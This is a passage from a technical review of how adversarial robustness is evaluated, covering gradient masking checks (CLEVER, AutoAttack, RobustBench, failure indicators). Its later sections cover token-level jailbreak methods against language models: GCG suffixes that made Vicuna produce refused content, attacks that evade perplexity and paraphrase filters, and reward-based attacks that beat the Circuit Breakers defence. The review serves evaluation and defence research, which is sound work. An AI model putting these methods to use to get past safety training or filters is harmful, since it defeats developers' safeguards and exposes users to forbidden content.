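If the 75.7% of Square Attacks that failed had each used all 5,000 queries, they alone would bring the overall average to at least 3,785. The reported average of 2,847 therefore probably covers only successful attacks. That is more than half the limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also give no black-box success rates for the undefended detector, so the reader can't tell how many failures the defence caused.

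The attack with a substitute derivative is the most relevant of the three because it accounts for the rounding and the randomness. It still did worse than the best ordinary gradient attack, which suggests that 50 iterations were too few or that the substitute was poor. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi attribute their results against that gradient attack to "gradient disruption" by the rounding, which describes masking.

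Their theoretical argument for rounding also has a gap. They state that when a feature is rounded to b bits, its rounded value stays the same for any change smaller than 2⁷⁻ᵇ, or 8 units on a 256-step scale when b = 4. That holds only for a value in the middle of its rounding interval. Near a boundary, a much smaller change can alter the rounded value, as it can for pixels. At four bits, for example, 7.9 rounds to 0 and 8.1 rounds to 16. With 2,381 features, an attacker will usually find some close to a boundary.

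In tests that required altered programs to remain valid, the reported overall success rate was 24.9%, but that figure seems to correct for validity twice. Attacks fooled the detector 29.3% of the time, and 92.4% of altered files passed the validity checks. Multiplying these two rates gives 27.0%, and multiplying by 92.4% again gives 24.9%.

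## Scores and checks meant to reveal unusable gradients, 2018 to 2026

Testers can compute exact distances for only a few kinds of model. With any other system, a tester whose gradient attack has failed needs to know whether the gradient was usable. Since 2018, researchers have proposed scores and checks to find this out. Some examine the gradient, and others compare the results of several attacks.

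### CLEVER and the staircase

CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) is a score that avoids attacks altogether. It estimates how far an input can move before its label could change, based on how steeply the network's scores change nearby. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label, so that the rival cannot win while g is positive. If the gradient of g is never larger than L within a distance R of the input x₀, a change of size s can lower g by at most L·s. The score is therefore:

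ε = min( g(x₀)/L, R )

The norm used to measure the gradient must suit the norm that limits the change to the input. For an ℓ2 budget, this is also the ℓ2 norm, and for an ℓ∞ budget it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Nobody knows L for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it from the gradients at many random points around the input. It takes the largest gradient norm in each batch of points and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima to estimate the largest norm anywhere in the region. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used 200 batches of 1,024 points, or 204,800 gradients for each image and rival label.

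If L were exact, the score would be a true lower bound on the smallest successful change. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function, h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, in front of a fragile network. With c = 255, the steps are so fine that the network behaves almost as before and is just as fragile. But the gradient of the whole system is zero at almost every point, so every sampled gradient is zero and so is the estimate of L. The ratio g(x₀)/L is then infinite, and the score is R, its highest possible value.

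The rounding filter used earlier is this staircase with c = 10. At x = 0.43, the margin is g = 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05 and every sampled slope is zero, so CLEVER returns R. With R = 0.08, the score implies that no change of up to 0.08 can flip the decision, but moving x by 0.08, to 0.51, flips it. Goodfellow stressed that the failure comes without a warning. A user who gets a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the method didn't apply to it.

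CLEVER is intended only for functions that are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. A staircase function breaks this condition at each jump, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which satisfy it. If the ramps are narrow enough, random points almost never land on one.

For the one-number filter, 204,800 samples would miss every ramp 99% of the time only if the ramps took up less than about a twenty-millionth of each step. That is narrower than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so an ordinary program would treat such ramps as jumps. If a sample did land on a ramp, the slope would be enormous and the score would drop to nearly zero, which is also wrong. The ramps answer the objection in theory, but the concern on a real computer is the plain staircase.

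Goodfellow also argued that no program meets CLEVER's condition, because computers store numbers to limited precision, so any function that isn't constant changes in jumps. His practical example was the sigmoid, an S-shaped function used in some networks. When its input is far from zero, its slope can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

### What the reply settled

Weng and colleagues responded the same year by adding BPDA. At each sampled point x, they record the network's gradient at h(x). They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 photographs, excluding any that the network misclassified. The table gives the average ℓ2 scores and the average change that the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong optimisation attack, needed on the same images.

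| Rival label | No transformation | Three bits per channel | JPEG, quality 75 | Change found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, and Weng and colleagues concluded that the transformations add no robustness of their own. Attacks had already broken both transformations. The cause of the drop is unclear. Rounding an image may reduce the network's margin, or the gradients may be steeper at rounded images.

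The reply by Weng and colleagues settles the case where the tester knows about the component and has a good substitute for its derivative. It also answers most of the argument about limited precision, since backpropagation differentiates the intended formula and doesn't compare rounded outputs. It is less convincing on saturation. CLEVER uses the network's scores before the last step turns them into probabilities, which avoids saturation in that step, but a saturated sigmoid deeper in the network still produces a zero gradient. The reply also treats the staircase as a problem for attackers who estimate gradients from outputs, but Goodfellow's argument doesn't depend on such estimates, because the exact derivative is zero.

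They add that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails". But backpropagation runs without error through a rounding step and returns a zero gradient, and a tester who hasn't noticed the step has no reason to replace its derivative. The other remaining danger is a poor substitute for the derivative, such as treating DiffPure as the identity function in the backward pass.

CLEVER with BPDA can also overestimate the safe distance when the substitute is good, because the derivation assumes that g changes gradually, and a rounded system can jump. At x = 0.499, the filter's margin is still 0.05 and the substitute slope is 1, so the score gives a safe distance of 0.05. Any value above 0.50 flips the decision, so the true distance is 0.001 and the score is fifty times too high. At x = 0.43, the score is also 0.05, but the true distance is 0.07, so the score is a valid lower bound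 there.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues took a different approach in their 2018 study and listed five results that ought not to occur if a gradient attack is working:

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some inputs.
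4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each of these signs contradicts something that must be true of the best possible attack. For example, a white-box attacker can always run the black-box attack, and every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. A sign therefore shows that the attack was weaker than the best possible one, but all the attacks may be too weak even when no sign appears.

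Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, gives figures on how often this happens. The table lists five of the CIFAR-10 networks Gomes tested, with their accuracy under each attack. The attack budget is 8/255 in every column except the one with no limit. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA (black-box) | PGD without a limit | AutoAttack |
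|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 77.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0% | 39.0% |

The network trained on PGD examples behaved as expected. The one trained on single-step examples resisted only single-step attacks. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 raised its accuracy under FGSM from 77.0% to 88.5%, which is the fifth sign, and PGD broke it completely.

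The signs are much less help with the others. When tested with PGD, gradient clipping shows none of the signs for which Gomes gives figures, yet AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from 11.5% to 0%. On Feature Scatter, SPSA did better than PGD by half a point, which could easily be chance, and the unlimited attack succeeded on every image. A tester relying on the signs would probably have accepted an accuracy of 67%, which is at least 28 points too high. That network seems to have hindered SPSA as much as PGD.

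Gomes proposed graded measures in place of yes-or-no signs. One is the average norm of the gradient. A larger norm suggests a rougher loss and therefore more masking. This reasoning fits networks trained to defeat single-step attacks, but a system that rounds its input has a gradient norm of zero and would get the best possible score. FOSC, a convergence measure that some pre-screening gates compute from the gradient, is also zero for such a system.

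In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues include the five signs in a longer checklist. They ask testers to try at least one score-based and one label-only attack, and to compare attacks image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. They suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate still rises. They also ask designers to explain why any non-differentiable component is necessary, and testers to write a differentiable version of it or use BPDA.

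Another of their tests is especially useful for such components. The tester removes every part of the system meant to protect it and attacks what remains. If the unprotected model still resists, the attack is at fault. A spam filter that rounds its inputs to save memory, for instance, has no defence to remove, so the tester should immediately suspect any attack that fails on it.

Carlini and colleagues warned that their list was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some useless defences probably satisfy all of it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) report in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that later work found that the evaluations of 13 defences published after the guidelines had again overestimated robustness.

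### AutoAttack and its warnings

AutoAttack is an attempt to take the judgement out of testing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, argued that even careful testers go wrong because every attack needs its settings adjusted to each new defence. Their package has no settings to adjust. It runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

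- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss, for 100 steps;
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong labels;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that gives a wrong label, aimed at the same nine labels;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point found so far.

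The second loss repairs a kind of masking that has nothing to do with rounding steps. If a network gives the correct label a probability of almost 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. A designer can cause this without changing a single decision, simply by multiplying all the network's scores by a large number. Croce and Hein's replacement is a ratio, so that such a factor cancels:

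DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. AutoAttack's version, which targets one label at a time, has a slightly different denominator. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 79.7%, and the targeted version with the new loss reduced it to 41.2%.

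AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference was more than ten points for 13 of them. But its step-size rule and new loss cannot help when the component is flat, because a zero gradient produces no update at any step size and a ratio of constant scores also has zero gradient. Square Attack is the only one of AutoAttack's attacks that works without a gradient.

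Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack's four attacks on an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, which has a discontinuous function in every layer. Clean accuracy was 79.28%, and FAB didn't lower it at all. The two versions of Auto-PGD lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%. Square Attack, the only one of the four that doesn't use gradients, lowered it the most, to 20.44%. Together the attacks left 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% claimed for the defence. Tramèr and colleagues' dedicated attack left 0.16% on such a network, so AutoAttack revealed most of the defence's weakness but still overstated robust accuracy by about 18 points.

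Pintor and colleagues report that AutoAttack later gained automatic warnings that appear when the tested system behaves randomly or returns zero gradients. This is an improvement on CLEVER, which gives no warning, but users still have to notice the warnings and know how to respond. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes the warning about randomness as easy to miss. The recommended version of AutoAttack for randomised systems contains only gradient attacks, so a user who switches to it loses Square Attack, the only component unaffected by masked gradients.

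### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models and listed the best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure, since another attack may have lowered accuracy further.

The leaderboard's rules ask for models whose gradients with respect to the input are in general not zero, whose predictions involve no randomness, and which don't run an optimisation each time they classify an input. The rule on gradients excludes models that depend on rounding their inputs, because gradient attacks don't work on them, black-box attacks are weaker, and BPDA needs a substitute designed for each model, which is difficult to standardise.

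These rules are sensible for a ranking, but they limit what anyone can infer from it. AutoAttack's good record on the leaderboard comes from models with usable gradients, so it is little evidence of how well the package would test a classifier behind a JPEG filter. People can still use AutoAttack on such classifiers.

Pintor and colleagues also describe a flag that RobustBench added for doubtful results. It appears when Square Attack finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks do, which is the second of the five warning signs. Applied to Croce and Hein's 49 models, this rule would have flagged the k-winners-take-all network and eight of the nine networks for handwritten digits. One of those eight was mathematically proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97% and the best gradient attack to 94.88%, so the gradient attacks were slightly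 weak, but the network was as robust as it seemed. The size of the gap is more informative than its existence. It was 11.9 points for k-winners-take-all and between 0.6 and 5.6 points for the eight digit networks.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues looked inside the attack while it ran. They defined six indicators, each with a suggested repair.

| Indicator | Condition that triggers it | Repair |
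|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, over 100 points within a distance of 0.001 | Average over random draws or added noise |
| 3. Silent success | The attack returns a failed input after passing through a successful one | Return the best point found |
| 4. Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps, or a different step size |
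| 5. Transfer failure | The altered input fools a stand-in model but not the real system | Include every component in the attack |
| 6. Unconstrained failure | The attack fails with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The third indicator revealed a bug in the four most widely used Python attack libraries. Their PGD implementations returned the last point they reached, even if an earlier point had fooled the model.

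A defence based on JPEG compression set off two of the indicators. Its designers had said that they could not attack it directly because it was non-differentiable, a property that triggers the first indicator. They instead attacked the undefended network and tried the resulting images on the defended one. This left 74% accuracy, and the fifth indicator was active on 78% of images. Pintor and colleagues then used PGD with substitute derivatives for the compression and for an extra layer that distorts the scores, and accuracy fell to 1%.

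The first indicator was not triggered on k-winners-take-all. The network has jumps in every layer, but between them its gradient exists and isn't zero. The second indicator was triggered on all ten images in the sample because the loss changes sharply over tiny distances. Averaging gradients over 2,000 noisy copies and making the other repairs lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%, but the indicators for convergence and unlimited attacks were still triggered on some images. An average of gradients leaves out the jumps, which may be why this attack did less well than Tramèr and colleagues' attack.

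For the sixth indicator, Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a limit on perturbation size against six respected models, most of them from RobustBench. The attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable. One of the six was Carmon and colleagues' adversarially trained network, where the attack failed on four images. However, Gomes ran ordinary PGD without a limit on a network from the same paper and reduced its accuracy to 0%. The failure on Carmon and colleagues' network therefore probably comes from how Auto-PGD behaves without a limit, and is weak evidence that the network's robust accuracy within the normal budget is wrong.

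### A planted adversarial example

After all these checks, the tester still doesn't know whether there was an adversarial example to find. Carlini and colleagues suggested trying a new attack on a deliberately broken model, which is known to be vulnerable. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea into a test that uses the defended model itself.

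One test for weak attacks keeps the defended network, including any preprocessing, and replaces only its last layer with a new one that has two labels. The new layer is trained to give one label to points close to the original input and the other to a few chosen points near the edge of the perturbation budget. The modified network is then certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, and an adequate attack should find it. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attack in the original paper failed this test, and the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it.

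The same can be done with the rounding filter at a budget of 0.06, where it really is robust. The inputs within reach, from 0.37 to 0.49, round up to 0.4 or 0.5. The modified filter keeps the rounding but has a new final rule that rejects 0.4 and accepts 0.5, which makes 0.39 a known adversarial example. PGD started at 0.43 still gets a zero gradient, doesn't move, and fails the test. The attack with a substitute slope of 1, this time lowering the rounded value, reaches 0.39 in two steps of 0.02 and passes.

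The planted example must not be too easy to find. Here a random starting point has a 25% chance of landing in the rejected strip, so PGD with ten random starts would usually pass by luck, even if the gradient were useless. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a purely random attack to measure how hard the planted example is to find by chance. Passing is also limited evidence because the attack has found an example that the new last layer created, and adversarial examples may be harder to find with the original last layer.

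### Both kinds of check on the rounding filter

CLEVER, the warning about zero gradients and the first indicator all use the gradient. The five signs, the RobustBench flag and the planted example compare attack results. The table applies them to PGD started at 0.43, at the budget where the filter is vulnerable and the budget where it is robust.

| Check | Uses | Budget 0.08 (vulnerable) | Budget 0.06 (robust) |
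|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, with R set to the budget | gradient | safe up to 0.08 | safe up to 0.06 |
| Zero-gradient warning | gradient | warning | warning |
| One step against many | attack results | no warning | no warning |
| PGD without a limit | attack results | warning | warning |
| PGD with a larger budget | attack results | warning | warning |
| 72 random samples | attack results | warning, 99% of the time | no warning |
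| Black-box attack with wide steps | attack results | warning | no warning |
| Planted example | attack results | PGD fails | PGD fails |

The warnings at 0.06 are correct, because PGD can't test this filter whether or not it is robust. Only random sampling and the black-box attack distinguish the two budgets, because they find the actual adversarial example. They work so well because the filter takes only one number as input. In the version with ten numbers, random sampling would almost certainly fail, and a black-box attack that receives only the label gets the same one almost everywhere.

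The zero-gradient warning needs only one backward pass, but a small change to the filter defeats it. Suppose the filter rejects an input when h(x) − 0.01x is at least 0.55. The decisions at 0.43 and 0.51 stay the same, but the gradient is now −0.01 everywhere except at the jumps, so there is no warning. PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, moves down to 0.35, as far as possible from the adversarial example. CLEVER divides a margin of 0.0457 + 0.0086, or about 0.054, by 0.01 and again returns R, while random sampling still finds the failure.

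A deployed system can easily have one path that contains a rounding step and another that doesn't. The gradient then describes only the smooth path, even when the rounded path determines the decision. Although a zero gradient is good evidence of a problem, finding a non-zero gradient does little to rule one out.

### Smooth systems that mislead the checks

The fully differentiable system in *A Curious Case* also withstood most of the attacks in AutoAttack. It puts a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trains only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data and with very small updates. The trained denoiser changes images very little. When the classifier was an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack's gradient attacks left about 75% accuracy and its Square Attack left 1%, so the full suite correctly showed that the system was not robust.

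The result was different with a classifier that had already had some adversarial training at a budget of 2/255. The table shows the accuracy remaining as each group of attacks was added, at a test budget of 8/255, for one such system and for a set of three that alternate at random.

| Attacks | One system | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
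| Gradient attacks and Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from the classifier without its denoiser | 15.2% | 18.2% |

For one system, the large drop when Square Attack is added is a clear sign of masking, although the resulting 41.0% is still far too high. For the random set, the drop is only 1.6 points, so comparing black-box and gradient results would have given almost no sign that the figure was at least 72 points too high. Random choice weakens Square Attack because the attack compares the loss before and after each change, and the two losses may come from different models.

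A plot of accuracy against budget did reveal the problem. For these systems, accuracy fell slowly and didn't reach zero even at a budget of 1, where the attacker may replace the whole image. The transfer attack succeeded because its designers knew the denoiser hardly alters its input, so they could leave it out of the search.

Designers of new defences now often avoid non-differentiable steps because such steps can mask gradients. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted to rescale a network's internal signals with a step that keeps only the largest ones. They used a smooth approximation instead, citing the earlier failure of k-winners-take-all. On CIFAR-10, their module raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack.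 The smaller gain under the stronger attack suggests that the module makes PGD less effective as well as making the network more robust, so the PGD figure is unreliable even though the module is differentiable.

In Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), comparing attacks also exposed masking in some classifiers. A kernel machine classifies an input by its similarity to stored training examples. To save time, a random feature classifier approximates that similarity with several thousand waves of random frequency. On most of the models, the black-box attack SPSA was weaker than the white-box attacks PGD and Auto-PGD, as expected. But with random features for the Laplacian kernel, one measure of similarity, SPSA lowered robust accuracy much further than the white-box attacks did. Some of these classifiers also appeared robust to white-box attacks at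 very large budgets, which is another of the five signs.

Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the frequencies. For the Laplacian kernel, these come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does. A wave cos(wx) never adds more than 1 to the output, but its slope can be as large as w. With a single-number input and 20,000 waves, about 13 waves would have a frequency more than 1,000 times the typical size. Those few waves can dominate the gradient while contributing little to the decision. SPSA compares the outputs at two inputs some distance apart, so a fast wave can add no more to the difference than a slow one.

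The white-box attacks in this comparison were PGD and only the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, so the masking would probably have gone unnoticed without the SPSA runs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that there is no masking in the models where SPSA did worse. Feature Scatter is a reason for caution, since the PGD and SPSA estimates for it agreed to within half a point and both were at least 28 points too high.

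## Text tokens and language-model systems, 2018 to 2026

A tester can usually compute an accurate gradient with respect to a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts tokens. But an attacker can only replace whole tokens, and even the most similar token's embedding may be too far away for the gradient to predict the loss there accurately.

### How a gradient ranks token swaps

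Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient anyway. They attacked a classifier that processes news stories one character at a time. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list with an entry for every possible character, in which the current character's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the same result as looking the embedding up, and multiplication has a derivative. If g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the current embedding e_a, the estimated effect of replacing character a with character b is:

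L(b) − L(a) ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

This is a first-order approximation, which extends a straight line from the current point to the new one. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every possible replacement in every position, whereas exact measurement needs a separate forward pass for each. *CamoDocs* (2026) uses the same estimate for tokens because running the model on every token in a vocabulary at every step would take too much computation.

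Ebrahimi and colleagues changed at most 10% of the characters in each story and fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when they required it to be at least 90% confident in the wrong answer. Training the classifier on altered text cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%. Training it on small changes to the embeddings, which an attacker cannot make by typing, gave little protection against altered text, and the rate fell only to 87%.

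Replacing whole words was harder, because they permitted only substitutes with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. They found 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the texts tested. With so few permitted substitutes, a tester may not need the gradient. For example, if each of 20 words has ten permitted substitutes, there are 200 single replacements and 19,000 double ones. Running the classifier on all of them shows whether any change of one or two words alters its output.

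### When the estimate has the wrong sign

Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding is a single number e and the loss is 5 + e³ − 2e. As in most attacks on language models, the attacker wants to lower the loss, which makes the target output more probable. The current token has e = 0, so the loss is 5 and its slope is −2. The slope gives an estimated change of −2e for swapping in a token with embedding e, while the actual change is e³ − 2e.

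| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | −1 | −0.875 |
| C | 2 | −4 | +4 |
| D | −2 | +4 | −4 |

The gradient at the current token is exact, but the estimate based on it ranks the three candidates in reverse order. An attack that relied on this estimate would choose C and raise the loss. The error is e³, so it is 64 times as large for C as for B, which is a quarter as far from the current token. *GlitchMiner* (2024) treats the accuracy of this estimate as the core problem in token search and considers only tokens close to the current one. In this example, that limit would rule out C, but also D, the best choice.

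*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the estimate only to shortlist tokens for each position. GCG then runs the model on a random batch of shortlisted swaps and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. With a shortlist of two in the example, it would reject C and select B. It would miss D, because it checks only shortlisted tokens.

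Zou and colleagues searched for short strings to append to requests that Vicuna, an open chat model, would otherwise refuse. GCG made the model produce the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases. AutoPrompt, which uses the same estimate but considers only one position at a time, succeeded in 25% of cases. Two methods that searched over continuous values and then converted the result to tokens never succeeded.

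Later measurements suggest that the gradient in GCG is useful but noisy. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) searched for text that strongly activates chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For 50 features, it tested swaps from among the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across these ranks, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The gradient also undervalued many helpful swaps that the language model proposed, particularly punctuation and formatting tokens.

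GCG's results also varied between runs from the same starting text. They typically ranged over 20% of the highest activation known for the feature, so a single failed run is weak evidence. A beam search that used no gradient found a stronger activation than GCG on 43.6% of 486 features. Activating one feature is a different task from overcoming a refusal, but the token search is the same.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a low-compute prediction from a forward pass. The prediction need not be exact, because the attack still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep.

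### Adversarial inputs that text attacks missed

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), which appeared shortly before GCG, measured how often text attacks fail when a solution exists. ARCA and GBDA, two of the best methods then available, each succeeded against Vicuna at most 8% of the time, which could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak.

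To find out which, they built tests with known answers. They placed up to a million different token sequences before a fixed piece of text, ran the older model GPT-2 on each, and recorded outputs that occurred about once in a million runs. An attack then had to find a sequence that produced one of these rare outputs. Brute force solves every test by construction, but ARCA solved only 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to alter, the two attacks solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Their low success rates on Vicuna were therefore not evidence that it was robust.

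Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept both images and text. They ran PGD on the pixels, which reach the language model through a differentiable path, and the attack succeeded every time on all four systems. This shows that some embeddings lead to harmful output, though an image can produce embeddings that no sequence of tokens can. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed too, and GCG's results on Vicuna a month later supported this conjecture.

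### Simple defences and the cost of an attack

GCG in turn did badly against very simple defences. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried three:

- A perplexity filter blocks text that is very improbable according to a language model. GCG's strings are mostly gibberish, and at most 1% of them passed.
- Paraphrasing the request with another model cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack.
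- Splitting tokens into smaller pieces at random cut the rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but it also raised the success of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%.

All three had drawbacks. A version of the filter that examined short stretches of text also blocked about one in ten ordinary requests, and paraphrasing lowered answer quality by roughly 10%.

An informed attacker would account for the filter, so Jain and colleagues added perplexity to GCG's loss. The attack then had difficulty meeting both objectives. At one setting, strings of 20 tokens succeeded 32% of the time and strings of ten tokens 52%. An attacker with 20 tokens should do about as well as one with ten, so the search was evidently failing to find strings that existed. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had included a larger budget that does not raise the success rate in their list of warning signs. Paraphrasing was also less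 secure than it seemed, since GCG could find an input that made a known paraphraser return a chosen adversarial string word for word.

Jain and colleagues left open whether better text optimisers would arrive, and did not claim that the defences were sound. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change, since nobody checks whether a chatbot's input looks normal. Their own limit was 513,000 model evaluations, or 500 steps on each of two models, with one gradient and 512 forward passes per step. They estimated that such attacks require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

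### The other breaks in a deployed system

A deployed language model usually has several other components around it, and most of them interrupt the gradient. Something measurable remains in each case.

| Component | What interrupts the gradient | What a tester can still measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Fixed rules divide text into whole tokens | Gradients for the resulting tokens, and the effect of swaps |
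| Sampled reasoning and answers | The model draws each token at random | The probability of each sampled text, or the average result over many runs |
| Top-k retrieval | The system passes on the k most similar documents and drops the rest | Similarity scores, or which documents come back |
| Threshold filter | A score becomes "pass" or "block" | The score itself, or only the decision |
| Tool call | A separate program runs | The tool chosen, its inputs, and the result |
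| Outside model | Its weights are on someone else's computer | Its text, sometimes its probabilities, and the gradient of a stand-in model |

The tokeniser can create false successes. An optimiser may find that the tokens "study" and "ing" fool a model, but if an attacker types "studying", the tokeniser may return one token for the whole word. A tester therefore has to convert the tokens to text, tokenise that text, and attack the complete system again.

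Sampling has the opposite effect, because a single run can miss a failure, as it could with the diffusion purifiers. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a tester can fix one sampled chain of reasoning and differentiate the probability of the answer that follows, but that gradient leaves out the input's effect on which reasoning the model writes.

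For retrieval and filters, the score before the cut-off matters most. Suppose a system retrieves the two most similar documents, and the second scores 0.74 and the third 0.71. Raising the third document's score to 0.73 doesn't change which documents are retrieved, so an attacker needs to see the scores to know that the gap has shrunk from 0.03 to 0.01. The similarity score is normally differentiable too. A filter's confidence score works the same way.

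Tool calls and outside models often give only coarse information. A tester may learn whether an assistant sent an email, but not how close it came to sending one. If the only feedback is success or failure, most searches are little better than guessing until the first success.

### Rewards instead of a fixed target

GCG and similar attacks usually try to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement, because a single forward pass can score such a phrase. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, argued that testing with this objective can badly overestimate robustness. In one of their examples, the model was over 60% likely to begin with the target phrase, but then continued harmlessly. A better optimiser would not have fixed that, because it would only have made the same phrase more likely.

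They instead maximised the expected reward R(y) over answers y that the model might give to input x, with another language model judging how harmful each answer was. The gradient is:

∇ E[ R(y) ] = E[ R(y) ∇ log P(y | x) ]

The derivative applies only to the probability P(y | x), so the reward can be a yes-or-no verdict, a program's output or a human rating. Score-based attacks on images use the same idea, but they differentiate the distribution of the noise the attacker adds rather than the distribution of the model's answers.

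The attack draws a few answers and weights each by its reward minus the average reward of the others. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first answer gets a weight of +1 and the others −1/3 each, so the attack moves towards the first and away from the rest. If all four rewards are 0, all the weights are 0 and the attack has no direction to follow, just as PGD had none on the flat part of the rounding filter. Geisler and colleagues avoided this by shifting the average slightly and including answers that the model had not generated.

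Switching to the new objective, with everything else unchanged, roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B. Against Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model, the rate rose from 2% to 50%. About half of the defence's apparent robustness to GCG therefore came from the attack's choice of target.

This method still differentiates through the language model, so a retrieval step or tool call in between would stop it. Reinforcement learning can avoid that by using a second model to write the attacks. If the attacking model has parameters θ and writes text a with probability π_θ(a), then:

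∇_θ E[ R(a) ] = E[ R(a) ∇_θ log π_θ(a) ]

The derivative now passes only through the attacking model. The whole target, including its tokeniser, filters and tools, is inside R and does not need to be differentiable.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of these methods in *The Attacker Moves Second*, testing 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get content that the developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the system processes for an innocent user. Attack success rates were near zero in the original evaluations of most of these defences, but those evaluations used either static attacks (fixed lists of known attack texts) or general-purpose optimisers with small compute budgets.

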